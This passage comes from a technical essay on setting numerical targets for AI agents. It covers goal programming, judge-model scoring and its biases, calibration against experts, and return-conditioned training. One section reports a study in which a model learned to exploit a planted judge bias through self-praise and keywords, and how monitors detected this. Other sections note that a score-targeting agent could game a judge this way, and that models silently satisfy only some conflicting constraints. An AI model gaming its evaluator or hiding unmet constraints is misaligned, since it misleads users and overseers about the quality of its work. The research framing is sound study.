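Charnes and Cooper allow separate weights for falling short and for overshooting, so the doctor could penalise missing trials and ignore extra ones. She could also give coverage absolute priority, so that no reduction in length would make up for a missing trial. A goal can also be a range. In a programme for the US Coast Guard on oil spills, the penalty was constant and at its lowest when inspectors monitored between 20% and 40% of oil transfers.

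Unlike the algorithm of Dima and colleagues, goal programming gives an answer even if no plan meets the goals, because there is always a nearest one. But which plan is nearest depends on the units. If the doctor asks for ten trials in one page, the agent may find only two drafts that come close, one with ten trials in two pages and one with eight trials in one page. The first misses by one page and the second by two trials, so their total deviations are 1 and 2, and the first is nearer. If the agent instead measures length in hundreds of words, at 500 words a page, the first draft's deviation becomes 5 and the second is nearer.

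The engineer Andrzej Wierzbicki took the idea further. According to Wierzbicki (1979), in *The Use of Reference Objectives in Multiobjective Optimization*, any point can serve as a target, whether or not it is attainable. For criteria q<sub>i</sub> where less is better and targets t<sub>i</sub>, one of his formulas selects the option that minimises

−Σ<sub>i</sub> (q<sub>i</sub> − t<sub>i</sub>)<sup>2</sup> + ρ · Σ<sub>i</sub> max(0, q<sub>i</sub> − t<sub>i</sub>)<sup>2</sup>, with ρ > 1.

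The first sum is the squared distance from the target, and the second includes only the criteria on which the option is worse than the target. If an option is worse than the target on some criteria and better on none, the formula equals (ρ − 1) times the squared distance, so the nearest such option wins. If the target is easy to meet, the formula rewards going beyond it. For example, suppose the criteria are missed trials out of ten and number of pages, with a target of four for each. A draft that hits the target exactly scores 0, and a draft that misses no trials and takes two pages scores −20 and wins.

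This rule makes sense for a planner who always wants to do better. It is wrong for an agent whose designers want it to stop at the target, because it turns an easy target back into a quantity to maximise.

Wierzbicki acknowledges that the result depends on the scaling and the measure of distance, but considers this a technicality because he never meant the first answer to be final. The computer shows the user the best attainable result for the levels she requested, along with a few variants. She then accepts it or changes her levels. He proves that the gap between request and offer shrinks to zero if her changes stay within certain limits and the attainable region is convex. In his experience, people accept an offer after a few rounds anyway.

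### Thirty criteria, thirty-one policies

A rubric is the obvious source of several metrics for written work. The rubrics in *GDP.xlsx* (2026), a test of language models on professional spreadsheets, have 3 to 30 criteria, about 11 on average. *LifeSearch* (2026), which tests agents that write research reports, averages 19.8 criteria per task. In *FinProBench* (2026), a test of financial agents, the median is 43.

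A rubric with 30 criteria needs 31 reference policies, which for a language model could be 31 different prompts. To estimate the expected scores for each prompt, a developer might have the judge mark 20 drafts per prompt on all 30 criteria, for a total of 18,600 verdicts for one review. These estimates would apply only at the starting point, and the agent would need new ones after each search and each paragraph because the simplex moves.

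Most of these criteria also don't add up step by step. Length does, since every paragraph adds to it, but a review can be clear for nine pages and contradict itself on the tenth. As with a single mark, the agent can treat the whole vector of marks as a single increment at the end. But then it learns nothing about its totals along the way, and all its simplices are predictions of how a judge will mark a review that hasn't been written yet.

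If each criterion is a yes-or-no question, the targets can again be probabilities, and Dima and colleagues suggest setting a minimum for each desirable result and a maximum for each undesirable one. The doctor might require each of 30 criteria to hold with a probability of at least 95%. If the criteria fail independently, a review could still meet all 30 only 0.95<sup>30</sup> ≈ 21% of the time. To control the chance of meeting them all, she would have to add "meets every criterion" as a separate metric. *GDP.xlsx* ranks models by the share of attempts that satisfy the whole rubric.

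Averages are especially misleading when meeting one criterion makes another harder to meet. In 39 of the 70 tasks in *GDP.xlsx*, one criterion requires the answer to include every item in a set and another forbids any other item. A prompt that makes the model list everything plausible may always pass the first and fail the second, and a prompt that makes it very cautious may do the reverse. Using each prompt half the time would then give a 50% pass rate on each criterion, although no answer passes both.

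### Criteria that move together

The algorithm assumes that every simplex has its full dimension: a triangle, for example, must have some area. Dima and colleagues expect this to be true almost always if there are enough actions with varied consequences. Judges' marks are a harder case, because if a judge who finds a review thorough nearly always finds it accurate too, the reference policies lie almost on a line. The triangle is then so thin that a small error in estimating one corner can change whether a target seems reachable.

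Experiments with simpler measures suggest that the problem is real. In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) had language models rewrite texts towards targets for reading difficulty, formality, vocabulary variety and length, each on a scale from 0 to 1. They measured the results with formulas instead of a judge, so they could compute exactly how far each result was from its target. The median distance for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 was 0.452, compared with 0.770 for levels picked at random.

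Much of the error came from changes that nobody requested. When asked for a text harder to read, the model also made it more formal. The median error was 0.535 for requests that went against this tendency, such as harder to read but less formal, and 0.404 for requests that went with it. The prompts expressed the targets in words like "slightly" and "much", so part of the error may come from vagueness. The models are also no longer current.

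Picking the best of several attempts reduced the error, but each doubling of the number of attempts lowered it by at most 0.031. The best of four attempts from a model with 8 billion parameters came closer to the target than a single attempt by GPT-4.1 (0.404 against 0.429). Chang and colleagues then trained the small model to reduce the distance on two of the measures, difficulty and formality, and its mean error fell from 0.300 to 0.119. When they rewarded it only for avoiding unrequested changes, it did so, but it missed the size of the requested change by more than it had before training.

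### Training towards a set

A developer can also aim a model at a set without planning over states. The idea goes back to David Blackwell's theorem about repeated games in which each round's payoff is a vector. According to *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a convex set is approachable if the player has a strategy that brings the average payoff ever closer to the set, whatever the opponent does.

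*An Online Multiobjective Policy Gradient for Long-run Average-reward Markov Decision Process* (2025) describes how to steer towards such a set. The agent finds the point in the set nearest to its current average and, for now, optimises only for progress in that direction. For example, if the target is seven to nine trials in four to six pages, and the agent's reviews so far average nine trials in eight pages, the nearest point is nine trials in six pages, so the agent tries only to make the next review shorter.

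Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, use a similar method to train language models on several objectives, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Their target set contains every vector z of expected rewards with

(Σ<sub>i</sub> α<sub>i</sub> z<sub>i</sub><sup>p</sup>)<sup>1/p</sup> ≥ c.

Here α<sub>i</sub> is the weight of objective i, and p, which is at most 1, determines how far a high reward on one objective can make up for a low one on another. With p = 1, the left side is an ordinary weighted average, so rewards of 9 and 3 with equal weights average 6 and meet a level of 5. As p goes to minus infinity, the left side approaches the lowest reward, so the same pair fails because 3 is below 5. The developer either gets the level c from people or finds it by trial and error.

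Xiong and Singh show that with p = 1 and a level c at or above the best that any policy can achieve, minimising the distance to the set is the same as maximising the weighted sum of the rewards, apart from the usual penalty for drifting from the original model. A developer who sets an unreachable level has therefore built an ordinary maximiser, perhaps without realising it.

### Asking for a combination that does not exist

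Users can easily make this mistake with several targets, because each may be reasonable by itself. The doctor can't know whether the agent can fit ten trials on one page until someone tries. The algorithm of Dima and colleagues has to start from a feasible point in her set. In a small simulated world, the agent can work out that no such point exists. An agent writing a review can only report that none of its prompts met both targets, which may mean that the combination is impossible or that the agent lacked the right prompt.

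If the agent falls back on the nearest attainable result, the choice of units determines, without her knowing, whether she loses two trials or gets an extra page. Under Wierzbicki's procedure, the agent would instead tell her that it can fit eight trials on one page or ten on two, and she would choose.

Language models do not reliably tell the user about conflicts between targets unprompted. *ConInstruct* (2025) tested models on instructions with conflicting constraints. The proprietary models were good at detecting the conflicts when asked to look for them, but they often wrote a response that satisfied only some of the constraints without telling the user. A doctor who receives a one-page review of eight trials from such a model may assume that there were only eight trials.

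## A judge model's score as the target

The simplest way to give an agent a numerical target is to have an LLM judge score its draft and let the agent revise until the score is at least 8 out of 10. This requires no world model or reference policies. If the doctor accepts her review because it reached that score, the quality of the review depends on how the judge arrives at an 8 and how closely the judge's scores match a geriatrician's opinion.

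### Three ways to make a score

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing a probability for every token that could come next. Suppose the judge model is about to score a draft and gives "8" a probability of 0.6, "7" 0.3 and "6" 0.1.

Usually, the judge prints one number. If it always prints the most likely one, the draft gets an 8 and passes. If it samples a number according to the probabilities, the draft passes 60% of the time. An agent that can submit the same draft up to five times then has a 1 − 0.4<sup>5</sup> ≈ 99% chance of passing.

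Judges also use only part of the scale. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) had the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 rate the negativity of campaign advertisements from 1 to 9, and it gave most of them either a 1 or an 8. A finer scale does not necessarily help. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score chatbot answers from 0 to 100, and the model used only about 20 different values. If a judge gives scores of 80 and 85 but nothing in between, thresholds of 81 and 85 set the same target.

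A second method is to average the possible marks, weighted by their probabilities:

score = Σ<sub>n</sub> n · P(n) / Σ<sub>n</sub> P(n),

where n runs over the marks on the scale. The draft now gets 0.6 × 8 + 0.3 × 7 + 0.1 × 6 = 7.5 and fails, although neither the judge nor the threshold has changed. Submitting it again doesn't help, because the average involves no random choice. Licht and colleagues found that these averages measured their texts better than single numbers did. The gain is smaller when the judge puts nearly all the probability on one mark, as the larger of two Llama models tended to do.

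Averaging can also produce badly wrong scores when marks have two digits. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a judge that wrote its marks out of 100 one digit at a time. An average over the first token would have turned an 85 into an 8, and every answer would have failed the threshold without any error message.

The third method asks the judge which of two texts is better and works out scores from many such comparisons. The standard tool is the Bradley–Terry model, in which text i has a strength z<sub>i</sub> and beats text j with probability

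P(i beats j) = e<sup>z<sub>i</sub></sup> / (e<sup>z<sub>i</sub></sup> + e<sup>z<sub>j</sub></sup>).

Adding the same constant to every strength leaves all these probabilities unchanged, so a strength can't be read as a score like 8 out of 10 until someone fixes a point on the scale. *JP-TL-Bench* (2026), a test of translation models, does this by comparing every candidate with the same frozen set of anchors and converting the resulting strength to a score from 0 to 10. The simplest conversion is 10 / (1 + e<sup>−z</sup>), with z measured from the average anchor. With that conversion, a text that scores 8 beats an average anchor 80% of the time.

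Comparisons can recover distinctions that single scores lose. Landesberg's judge gave both answers the same score in 60% of 7,000 pairs, but called only 4% of the pairs ties when it compared the answers side by side. Comparisons may also suit the doctor better, because she can read the anchors. If she uses reviews she accepted in the past, she knows what a new review has to beat.

A target of "8 out of 10" is incomplete until the developer states the scale and the method. Liu, James and colleagues (2026) found in *JudgeMoE* that the best range of marks varied with the judge and the dataset, so there is no generally best scale to use by default.

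### How reliable the scores are

In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025), twelve judges scored the same answers ten times each. The most consistent judges gave their own most frequent score 70% to 80% of the time, and the least consistent 40% to 50%. These judges were open models that are now old, but the problem persists. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), repeating an unchanged test with an LLM judge moved the overall score by about one point but changed the outcome for 21.2% of the individual prompts, which is the relevant figure for the doctor's single review.

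A judge model's scores vary less between runs when the grading is narrow and factual. In *ListQA* (2026), where the judge checks lists of facts, 86% to 90% of answers got the same score in all five runs.

The judges that Girrbach and colleagues tested also tended to give high scores. On a scale from 1 to 10, they often gave the better answer in a pair more than 8, and two of them gave the worse answers an average between 7 and 8. A minimum score of 8 from such a judge would exclude few answers.

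An agent that revises a review needs the judge to tell apart drafts of the same text, which is harder than telling good answers from bad ones in general. Landesberg measured the difference on 5,000 chatbot prompts with four answers each. Across all answers, the judge's scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was only 0.27, because much of the overall agreement came from prompts on which all the answers were good or all were poor. Choosing the answer the judge scored highest improved on a random choice by 21% as much as a perfect judge's choice would have.

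Judges also differ in how strict they are. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had twelve models mark 977 practice essays for a Brazilian school examination, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The most lenient model averaged 30 points above the human marks and the strictest 189 points below them. That gap is equivalent to about 2.2 points on a ten-point scale. Yet all twelve had similar correlations with the human marks, between 0.47 and 0.56, because correlation does not depend on how high or low a judge's marks are overall. A developer who picks a judge by its correlation therefore still doesn't know how good a response must be to score 8.

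The best judges come fairly close to people at ranking essays. Sunkavalli also used four sets of English essays, each marked by two trained raters. Depending on the set, the best judge's marks had a correlation of 0.51 to 0.69 with one rater's, compared with 0.62 to 0.77 between the two raters. But the two raters' average marks differed by at most 1% of the scale, while the judges' average marks differed by 15% to 33%.

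A judge model's good agreement with people on typical work can hide failures on difficult work. *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (2026) examines a judge that a company used to check database queries. Its agreement with people, measured on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.42 on a random sample and 0.04 on answers that the judge had flagged as wrong. Removing one misleading input from the judge's prompt raised the second figure to 0.37. Agreement also depends on which model is the judge. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports that, on a set of hard comparisons, agreement was 0.875 for Claude Opus 4.6 and averaged 0.467 for three OpenAI models, including GPT-5.4.

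### Length, confidence and self-praise

In 2023, the best-known bias of LLM judges was favouring an answer for its position in a pair. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) finds that this bias has almost disappeared from current judges, but that all five of the 2026 models it tested had a bias related to length. *Reliability without Validity* found almost no length bias in 21 judges, though it measured this in only one way and warns against generalising. The findings probably differ because the papers used different tests. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested for length bias directly by having a model pad answers without adding facts. Three of the five judges leaned towards the padded version, and a Claude model leaned slightly against it.

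A confident tone also helps an answer win. In *JudgeProfile* (2026), more assertive answers tended to win, but so did deeper and more specific ones, so the assertive answers may simply have been better. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) provides stronger evidence because it changed only how confident one of the answers sounded. With ordinary prompts, this shifted the probability of a verdict by 4 to 11 percentage points. One way of prompting the judge cut the shift to at most 2 points, while another made it larger. This bias is a problem for a medical review, where the honest conclusion is often that the trials disagree.

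Researchers have mostly observed self-praise in training. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, June 2026) reports that several teams trained models on judges' scores and found that the models learned to praise their own answers. The study reproduces this under controlled conditions.

### A judge with a known bias

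Wang and colleagues model a judge's score as a sum of three parts:

score = true quality + bias + noise.

The bias depends on features of the text unrelated to the task, and the noise is random. In their definition, reward hacking occurs when training raises the bias while true quality stays the same or falls. An ordinary judge gives only the sum of true quality, bias and noise, so nobody can see this happening.

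They therefore built a judge with a known bias. One model scored each answer against a rubric. A second copy of the same model checked for one irrelevant feature and added 0.5 to the score if it was present. This bonus was large, since a rubric score above 0.5 already counted as success. The feature was either certain words, a warm tone with good wishes, praise of the answer itself or a particular layout. They then trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to maximise the total, trying each feature on both health questions (the HealthBench dataset) and general instructions (VerInstruct).

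The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight cases. The exceptions were tone on general instructions and layout on health questions, perhaps because the model rarely produced those features there and so had little chance to discover the bonus. The researchers dated the start of exploitation to the first training step at which the total had diverged from the rubric score and the feature had become common among the top-scoring answers. They repeated this with twelve combinations of thresholds and took the most frequent result. The last column of the table gives the estimates from their best automatic detector.

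| Task | Rewarded feature | Exploitation began (step) | Detector's estimate (step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health questions | Tone | 68 | 75 |
| Health questions | Certain words | 91 | 86 |
| General instructions | Certain words | 116 | 132 |
| General instructions | Layout | 301 | 383 |
| Health questions | Self-praise | 460 | 454 |
| General instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 482 |

Self-praise took longest to appear. In the first 60 steps it was less common in successful answers than in unsuccessful ones, so the pressure to do the task well initially worked against it. The features that training exploited early were about equally common in both. Six runs are few, but the order makes sense, because training can find a bias most easily when good answers already tend to trigger it. Length and confidence are therefore a concern, since they probably accompany good work quite often.

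The damage depended on the bonus. On health questions, the model scored 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training on the rubric score alone. With the bonus for self-praise, it fell below its starting score, to 36.1, but with the bonus for certain words it still improved to 44.4.

The detector is a language-model agent that reads the training log, including the answers and their total scores, but not the separate bonus. It compares early and late answers, proposes a feature that may be raising the score, and runs calculations to find when that feature spread. It found the exploitation in all six runs and dated it to within 16 steps in five. In the layout run it was 82 steps late, although exploitation there grew so gradually that the twelve combinations gave dates from step 301 to step 443. General-purpose coding agents also noticed the exploitation every time but dated it less accurately.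 Simpler monitors, which read a few answers at fixed steps, missed it in three of the six runs, and showing them the scores did not help.

Each of the six runs contained exploitation of exactly one planted bias, so the comparison does not measure false alarms or performance on the mix of biases in an ordinary judge. The experiment also uses another LLM judge to measure "true quality", and that judge may have biases of its own.

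Wang and colleagues trained their model to maximize its score, but an agent that stops once it reaches 8 still has an incentive to add self-praise to a review that scores 7.5. Adding self-praise is easier than finding the trials missing from the review. Even the untrained Qwen3-4B praised its own answer in 95% of attempts when asked to.

### What a score of 8 implies

The same sum shows how much quality a threshold buys. Suppose that the true quality of the agent's drafts, Q, has a normal distribution with mean 6 and standard deviation 1. The judge's score is S = Q + ε, where the error ε is also normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and is independent of the quality. If a draft scores exactly s, its expected quality is

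E[Q | S = s] = 6 + k · (s − 6), where k = (variance of Q) / (variance of Q + variance of ε) = 1/2.

A draft with a score of 8 therefore has an expected quality of 7. Its score is two points above the mean, and on average one of those points comes from quality and the other from luck, because mediocre drafts with lucky scores are more common than excellent drafts. The chance that its quality is 8 or higher is about 8%.

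If the agent accepts any draft with a score of 8 or more, some accepted drafts will have scored 9 or 10, and the expected quality rises to about 7.3. About 7.9% of drafts pass, so the agent needs nearly 13 attempts on average. To get an expected quality of 8, the doctor would have to require a score of 10, and about one draft in 430 scores that high.

Suppose the judge also adds 0.5 to every score it gives this agent, perhaps because the agent's style is confident, and nobody notices. A score of exactly 8 then implies an expected quality of 6 + ½ × (8 − 6.5) = 6.75. If 8 is the minimum score, the expected quality of passing drafts falls from 7.3 to 7.1, while the share of drafts that pass rises from 7.9% to 14.4%. This looks like an improvement to the developer, because the agent now reaches its target in about half as many attempts. A developer who knew about the bias could cancel it by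 raising the threshold to 8.5.

The example's correlation of 0.71 between scores and quality may be too high for real judges. At a correlation of 0.5, close to what Sunkavalli measured, a score of 8 would imply an expected quality of only 6.5. Errors in the human marks account for part of that low correlation, so the true correlation may be somewhere between the two.

Averaging a judge's repeated scores removes only the error that changes from run to run. In Sunkavalli's data, that error made up 7.8% of the total variation in marks. Another 14.3% came from stable disagreements between judges about particular essays, which asking the same judge again does not remove.

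### When the agent searches for the judge's errors

The calculation assumes normal distributions, errors independent of quality and of one another, and a scale with no upper limit. Real scores stop at 10 and cluster on a few values, which changes the exact figures. The independence assumption matters more, because the agent chooses the judge's input.

When an agent tries many styles, layouts and tones, the judge's errors vary more from draft to draft. If their standard deviation doubles to 2 while quality varies as before, k falls to 1/5 and a score of 8 implies a quality of 6.4. If the agent learns that a certain phrase adds two points, an average draft containing it will score 8 or more about half the time, but its expected quality is still 6. The formula no longer applies in that case because the agent now controls the error.

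The result also depends on how much the drafts differ. If the judge's errors have a standard deviation of 1 but the quality of one review's drafts has a standard deviation of only 0.5, k is again 1/5. The same judge is therefore less informative about similar drafts than about a mixed collection. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) makes a related point about a common reliability statistic. The statistic was 0.52 for one set of answers, but it would have been the same for a judge that made no errors, so it mostly described the answers.

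In *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition*, Kim (2026) tested judge-guided revision on a task with a known right answer, turning pictures of tables into code. Revision produced some better versions, but no rule for choosing among them by the judge's score beat the first attempt on both datasets. The task is unlike writing a review, and the model was small, but checking a table against its picture is easier than judging a review.

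### Calibration against experts

The best available remedy for these problems is to calibrate the judge's scores against experts' scores. Experts and the judge score the same sample of outputs, and the developer fits a rule that converts the judge's scores into estimates of the experts' scores. The simplest rule subtracts the average difference between the two. A linear rule also corrects for a judge that spreads its scores too widely or too narrowly. If experts give an average of 7 to drafts that the judge scores at 8, the developer can report a 7 or raise the threshold.

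Sunkavalli tested calibration on the Brazilian essays. Without it, the judges' typical error was 191 points out of 1,000. Subtracting the average difference reduced the error to 167 with 10 human-marked essays, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100, and a linear rule reduced it to 154. Ten essays were therefore enough for most of the improvement, but most of the error remained even with the linear rule.

The effect on a pass mark is larger. With a pass mark of 600, one strict judge wrongly failed 56% of all the essays. Calibration on 100 essays cut this to 10%, but wrongly passed essays rose from 1% to 16%. The judge still got about a quarter of the essays wrong, and Sunkavalli concludes that none of the twelve judges is fit to make pass-or-fail decisions without human help.

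A developer can also use the experts' marks to improve the judge itself. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a loop in which the developer compares the judge's marks with the experts', studies the disagreements, changes the judge's prompt and repeats the process. This can remove mistakes that no conversion rule would correct, but the new prompt needs testing on items that weren't used to tune it.

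A calibration is valid only for one judge, one prompt and one kind of task. When Sunkavalli replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6, the marks for the same essays fell by 133 points on average. All five version changes in the study shifted the marks, and one model became unavailable partway through. Re-marking 20 essays with the new version was usually enough to detect four of the five shifts, but detecting the smallest took about 100.

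Changing the judge's prompt can have a similar effect. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, asking the judge for only a verdict lowered the overall score by about four points and changed many more individual outcomes than repeating the run unchanged did. When Sunkavalli reworded the marking instructions, the ranking of judges by strictness stayed nearly the same in Portuguese but not in English.

A calibration also doesn't carry over safely to other tasks. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) recommends a separate correction for each domain and each measure, and finds that corrections are dependable only where human raters agree. *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) lists using a single calibration for different tasks or rubrics as an open problem. For the doctor, this means cardiologists' marks on reviews of heart drugs may be of little use for correcting a judge's marks on a review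 of falls.

A developer can at least check whether a calibration still holds. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) calibrate cheap judge scores on a small sample of reference judgements, then test the calibration on a further sample from each new system. If the calibration fails the test, their method reports no quality level for that system. In their experiment, the test flagged a system built to mislead the judge. With reference judgements for 5% of the data, the method ranked pairs of systems correctly 99% of the time, at about a fourteenth of the cost of using the reference throughout.

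That check is especially important when an agent works towards the calibrated score, because its drafts may gradually become less like the ones the experts marked. The experts then have to keep marking recent reviews, including ones that passed. This is practical for a service that produces thousands of reviews, but a doctor who needs only one would do better to have the expert read it.

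## Asking a trained model for a stated score

When an agent revises a draft until a judge gives it an 8, each score comes only after the draft is written. A developer can instead make the score an input by training a model on examples labelled with the scores they received. The user states the score she wants before the model starts, and the model imitates the training examples that got that score. If this works, a request for a 6 produces a 6, even though the model could do better.

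### Decision transformers

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, tried this on Atari games and simulated robots. They took recordings of past play, much of it mediocre, and wrote each one as a sequence

R<sub>1</sub>, s<sub>1</sub>, a<sub>1</sub>, R<sub>2</sub>, s<sub>2</sub>, a<sub>2</sub>, …

where s<sub>t</sub> is the state at step t, a<sub>t</sub> is the action and R<sub>t</sub> is the return-to-go, the total reward from that step to the end. A transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, learned to predict each action from what came before it.

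When the trained model acts, nobody knows the future rewards, so the user supplies the first return-to-go. After each action, the program subtracts the reward just received. Dumas later found this subtraction more stable than rescaling. If the doctor asks for eight relevant trials and the first search finds three, the return-to-go drops to five. The model then imitates past searchers who were in a similar position and went on to find five more.

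The recordings don't need to contain skilled play. In one test, an agent had to pick up a key in the first room to open a door in the third. Random actions succeeded 3.1% of the time. A model trained on 10,000 recordings of random actions succeeded 94.6% of the time when asked for success, because it imitated the few recordings that had succeeded by chance.

A judge marks a review only once it is finished, so it matters whether the method works when all the reward comes at the end. Chen and colleagues tested this with three datasets from a simulated hopping robot. Delaying the reward lowered the model's scores only from 107.6 to 107.3, from 67.6 to 60.7, and from 82.7 to 78.5. With a standard method that estimates the value of each action, scores fell from 111.0 to 9.0, from 58.0 to 5.2, and from 48.6 to 2.0.

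### SteerLM: requesting a set of ratings

Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SteerLM*, applied the idea to chatbot answers. Their user requests a whole number from 0 to 9 for each of seven attributes: quality, helpfulness, creativity, humour, toxicity, violence and inappropriateness. Training took four steps:

1. They trained an attribute predictor, a language model that reads a prompt and an answer and writes out the seven ratings, on 48,800 conversations that people had rated.
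2. They used the predictor to label these conversations and 348,600 others.
3. They fine-tuned a second model to write each answer when given the prompt and the answer's ratings.
4. They asked this model for answers with a quality of 9, had the predictor rate the results, and fine-tuned the model again on those answers and ratings.

In the last step, each answer is labeled with the ratings it achieved rather than the ones requested. If the model is asked for a 9 and the predictor rates its answer a 6, the model is trained on that answer as an example of a 6.

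In 2023, a SteerLM model with 43 billion parameters scored 104.2% of ChatGPT-3.5's total on 80 prompts, with GPT-4 as the judge. Rankings by twelve volunteers implied that it would win 59% of comparisons with ChatGPT-3.5. Its answers were also about 60% longer, and GPT-4 tends to favour longer answers when judging.

Dong and colleagues also added the components one at a time. Fine-tuning without labels gave 79.7% of ChatGPT-3.5's score, and adding people's ratings as labels raised this to 96.2%. Training on only the 3,400 answers rated highest for quality gave 98.1%, so a user who always wants the best answer may need little more than good examples. Replacing people's ratings with the predictor's gave 102.7%, which they attribute to the predictor smoothing out noise and differences in strictness between raters.

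In all these comparisons, the SteerLM model was asked for 9 on quality and helpfulness and 0 on everything else, so they don't test whether asking for a 6 produces a 6.

Later work changed the scale and the source of the labels. *HelpSteer* (2023) describes a version with 70 billion parameters, nine labels and ratings from 0 to 4. In *Rewards-in-Context* (2024), Yang, Pan and colleagues write the scores of several reward models into the prompt, rescaled so that each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. *Steerable by Design* (2026) uses SteerLM-style labels as a baseline for a model that learns to respond to such signals during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training.

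### How closely results follow requests

Chen and colleagues reported that achieved returns rose with requested returns in every task and matched them almost perfectly in some. Later measurements are less favourable. In *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer*, Tanaka, Abe and colleagues (2024) requested seven evenly spaced returns, scaled so that the lowest was 0 and the highest 100, and recorded how far the achieved returns were from them on average. An agent that always scored 50 would miss by an average of 28.6.

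The table gives the results for four simulated robots. The varied data come from an agent's whole training history, including its early failures, and the uniform data come from a single moderately good policy.

| Robot | Varied data: original | Varied data: modified | Uniform data: original | Uniform data: modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 23.2 | 3.5 | 37.3 | 26.3 |
| HalfCheetah | 7.2 | 1.8 | 36.9 | 36.3 |
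| Hopper | 12.2 | 4.4 | 16.3 | 6.5 |
| Walker | 8.1 | 4.0 | 23.6 | 10.8 |

With uniform data, the original decision transformer did worse on two robots than an agent that always scored 50. Part of the difference between the datasets may come from the scale, because 100 points cover a smaller range of returns when all the recordings are similar.

Tanaka and colleagues trace the misses to the transformer's attention, which determines how much each part of the input affects the output. Attention weights add up to 1, and in the ant task most of the weight went to the states and very little to the requested return. The agent kept collecting reward at the same pace whatever the label was, and the remaining return ended far below zero. Their modified model processes the returns separately, so that states and actions can't take attention away from them.

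Data quality may also explain a disagreement about HalfCheetah. Chen and colleagues found that requested and achieved returns matched almost perfectly with varied data, but *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (Yang and Zhang, 2026) found that several versions of the decision transformer hardly responded to the requested return. Yang and Zhang add a penalty during training whenever a higher request leads to an action with a lower estimated value. This puts the model's actions in the right order, but it does not directly train the model to score 60 when asked for 60.

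SteerLM's original training has a similar gap. According to *HelpSteer2* (2024), it does not explicitly enforce that answers have the requested ratings. The revised method starts from Bayes' rule, by which the ideal model writes answer y to prompt x, given requested ratings v, with probability

P(y | x, v) ∝ P(y | x) · P(v | x, y).

The first factor is how likely the answer is when no ratings are requested, and the second is how likely the labeller is to give that answer the requested ratings. The revised method samples several answers per prompt and trains the model towards these probabilities.

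Two tests from 2026 measure more directly how closely language models match a requested level. *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?* (2026) tests requests to answer reasoning questions at a reduced accuracy. With only a prompt, a Claude model missed the requested accuracy by 23.8 percentage points on average, and an open model with 4 billion parameters missed it by 47.1. A fine-tuned control missed by 1.9 points, but only across targets of 80% and 60% of normal accuracy. It could not reduce accuracy far enough to reach a target of 20%.

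*Persona Dosing* (2026) uses activation steering, which changes a model's internal activations while it writes, to produce four levels of each of seven personality traits. The developer first measures how strongly each steering setting brings out the trait, then picks the setting for the requested level. Across three models, the average miss was 4.7 to 6.2 points, but only 14 to 22 of the 28 requests were reachable. This method could at least identify the unreachable requests in advance, which a model given a number in its prompt does not do by itself.

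### Levels and combinations the training data lack

A user can request a score that no training example achieved. *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that achieved returns rise with the requested return up to about the best return in the data, then drop sharply for higher requests. So if the best past search found ten trials, asking for fifteen may get the doctor fewer than asking for ten would. The drop doesn't always happen, since Chen and colleagues got returns above the best recorded one in the Atari game Seaquest.

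Even so, *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026) notes that researchers generally set the first return-to-go above the theoretical maximum to get as much reward as possible. They are then using a method designed for hitting a target to maximise reward. Yang and Zhang intend their model to behave this way, and they prove, under idealised assumptions, that it picks the action with the highest estimated value as the request grows without limit.

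When a prompt requests several scores, each value may be common in the data while the combination is rare. In the dialogue data that Yang, Pan and colleagues used, most answers had middling scores on two rewards and very few had high scores on both. To fill the gap, they generated new answers by requesting the maximum on every reward except one, which they set at random, and scored the answers with the reward models. They kept answers that passed a threshold, such as the 70th percentile, on at least one reward, and fine-tuned the model on those answers labelled with their actual scores. This can add combinations that the data lacked but the model can produce, but not ones that no answer could achieve.

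Their users give each reward a weight, and a formula converts the weights into requested scores. With two rewards, a weight of at least ½ becomes a request for the maximum score, and a weight of 0.3 becomes a request for a score 60% of the way up the range. At least one request is therefore always for the maximum. A developer who wanted an aspiration level could leave out the formula and let users enter the scores directly.

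Training on labels can also make a model's text worse. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) reports that a reimplementation of SteerLM drifted far from its starting model and produced text with very high perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model. The reimplementation used different data and labels from the original, so this may not be a general problem.

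### When a lucky result looks like a good action

A model can also fail at a level that the data contain, because it does not know why an example got its score. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, show that with unlimited data the model takes action a in state s, given a requested return g, with probability

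P(a | s, g) = P(a | s) · P(g | s, a) / P(g | s).

The probabilities on the right all describe the recordings, so the model favours actions that often preceded a return of g, whether the actions caused that return or luck did.

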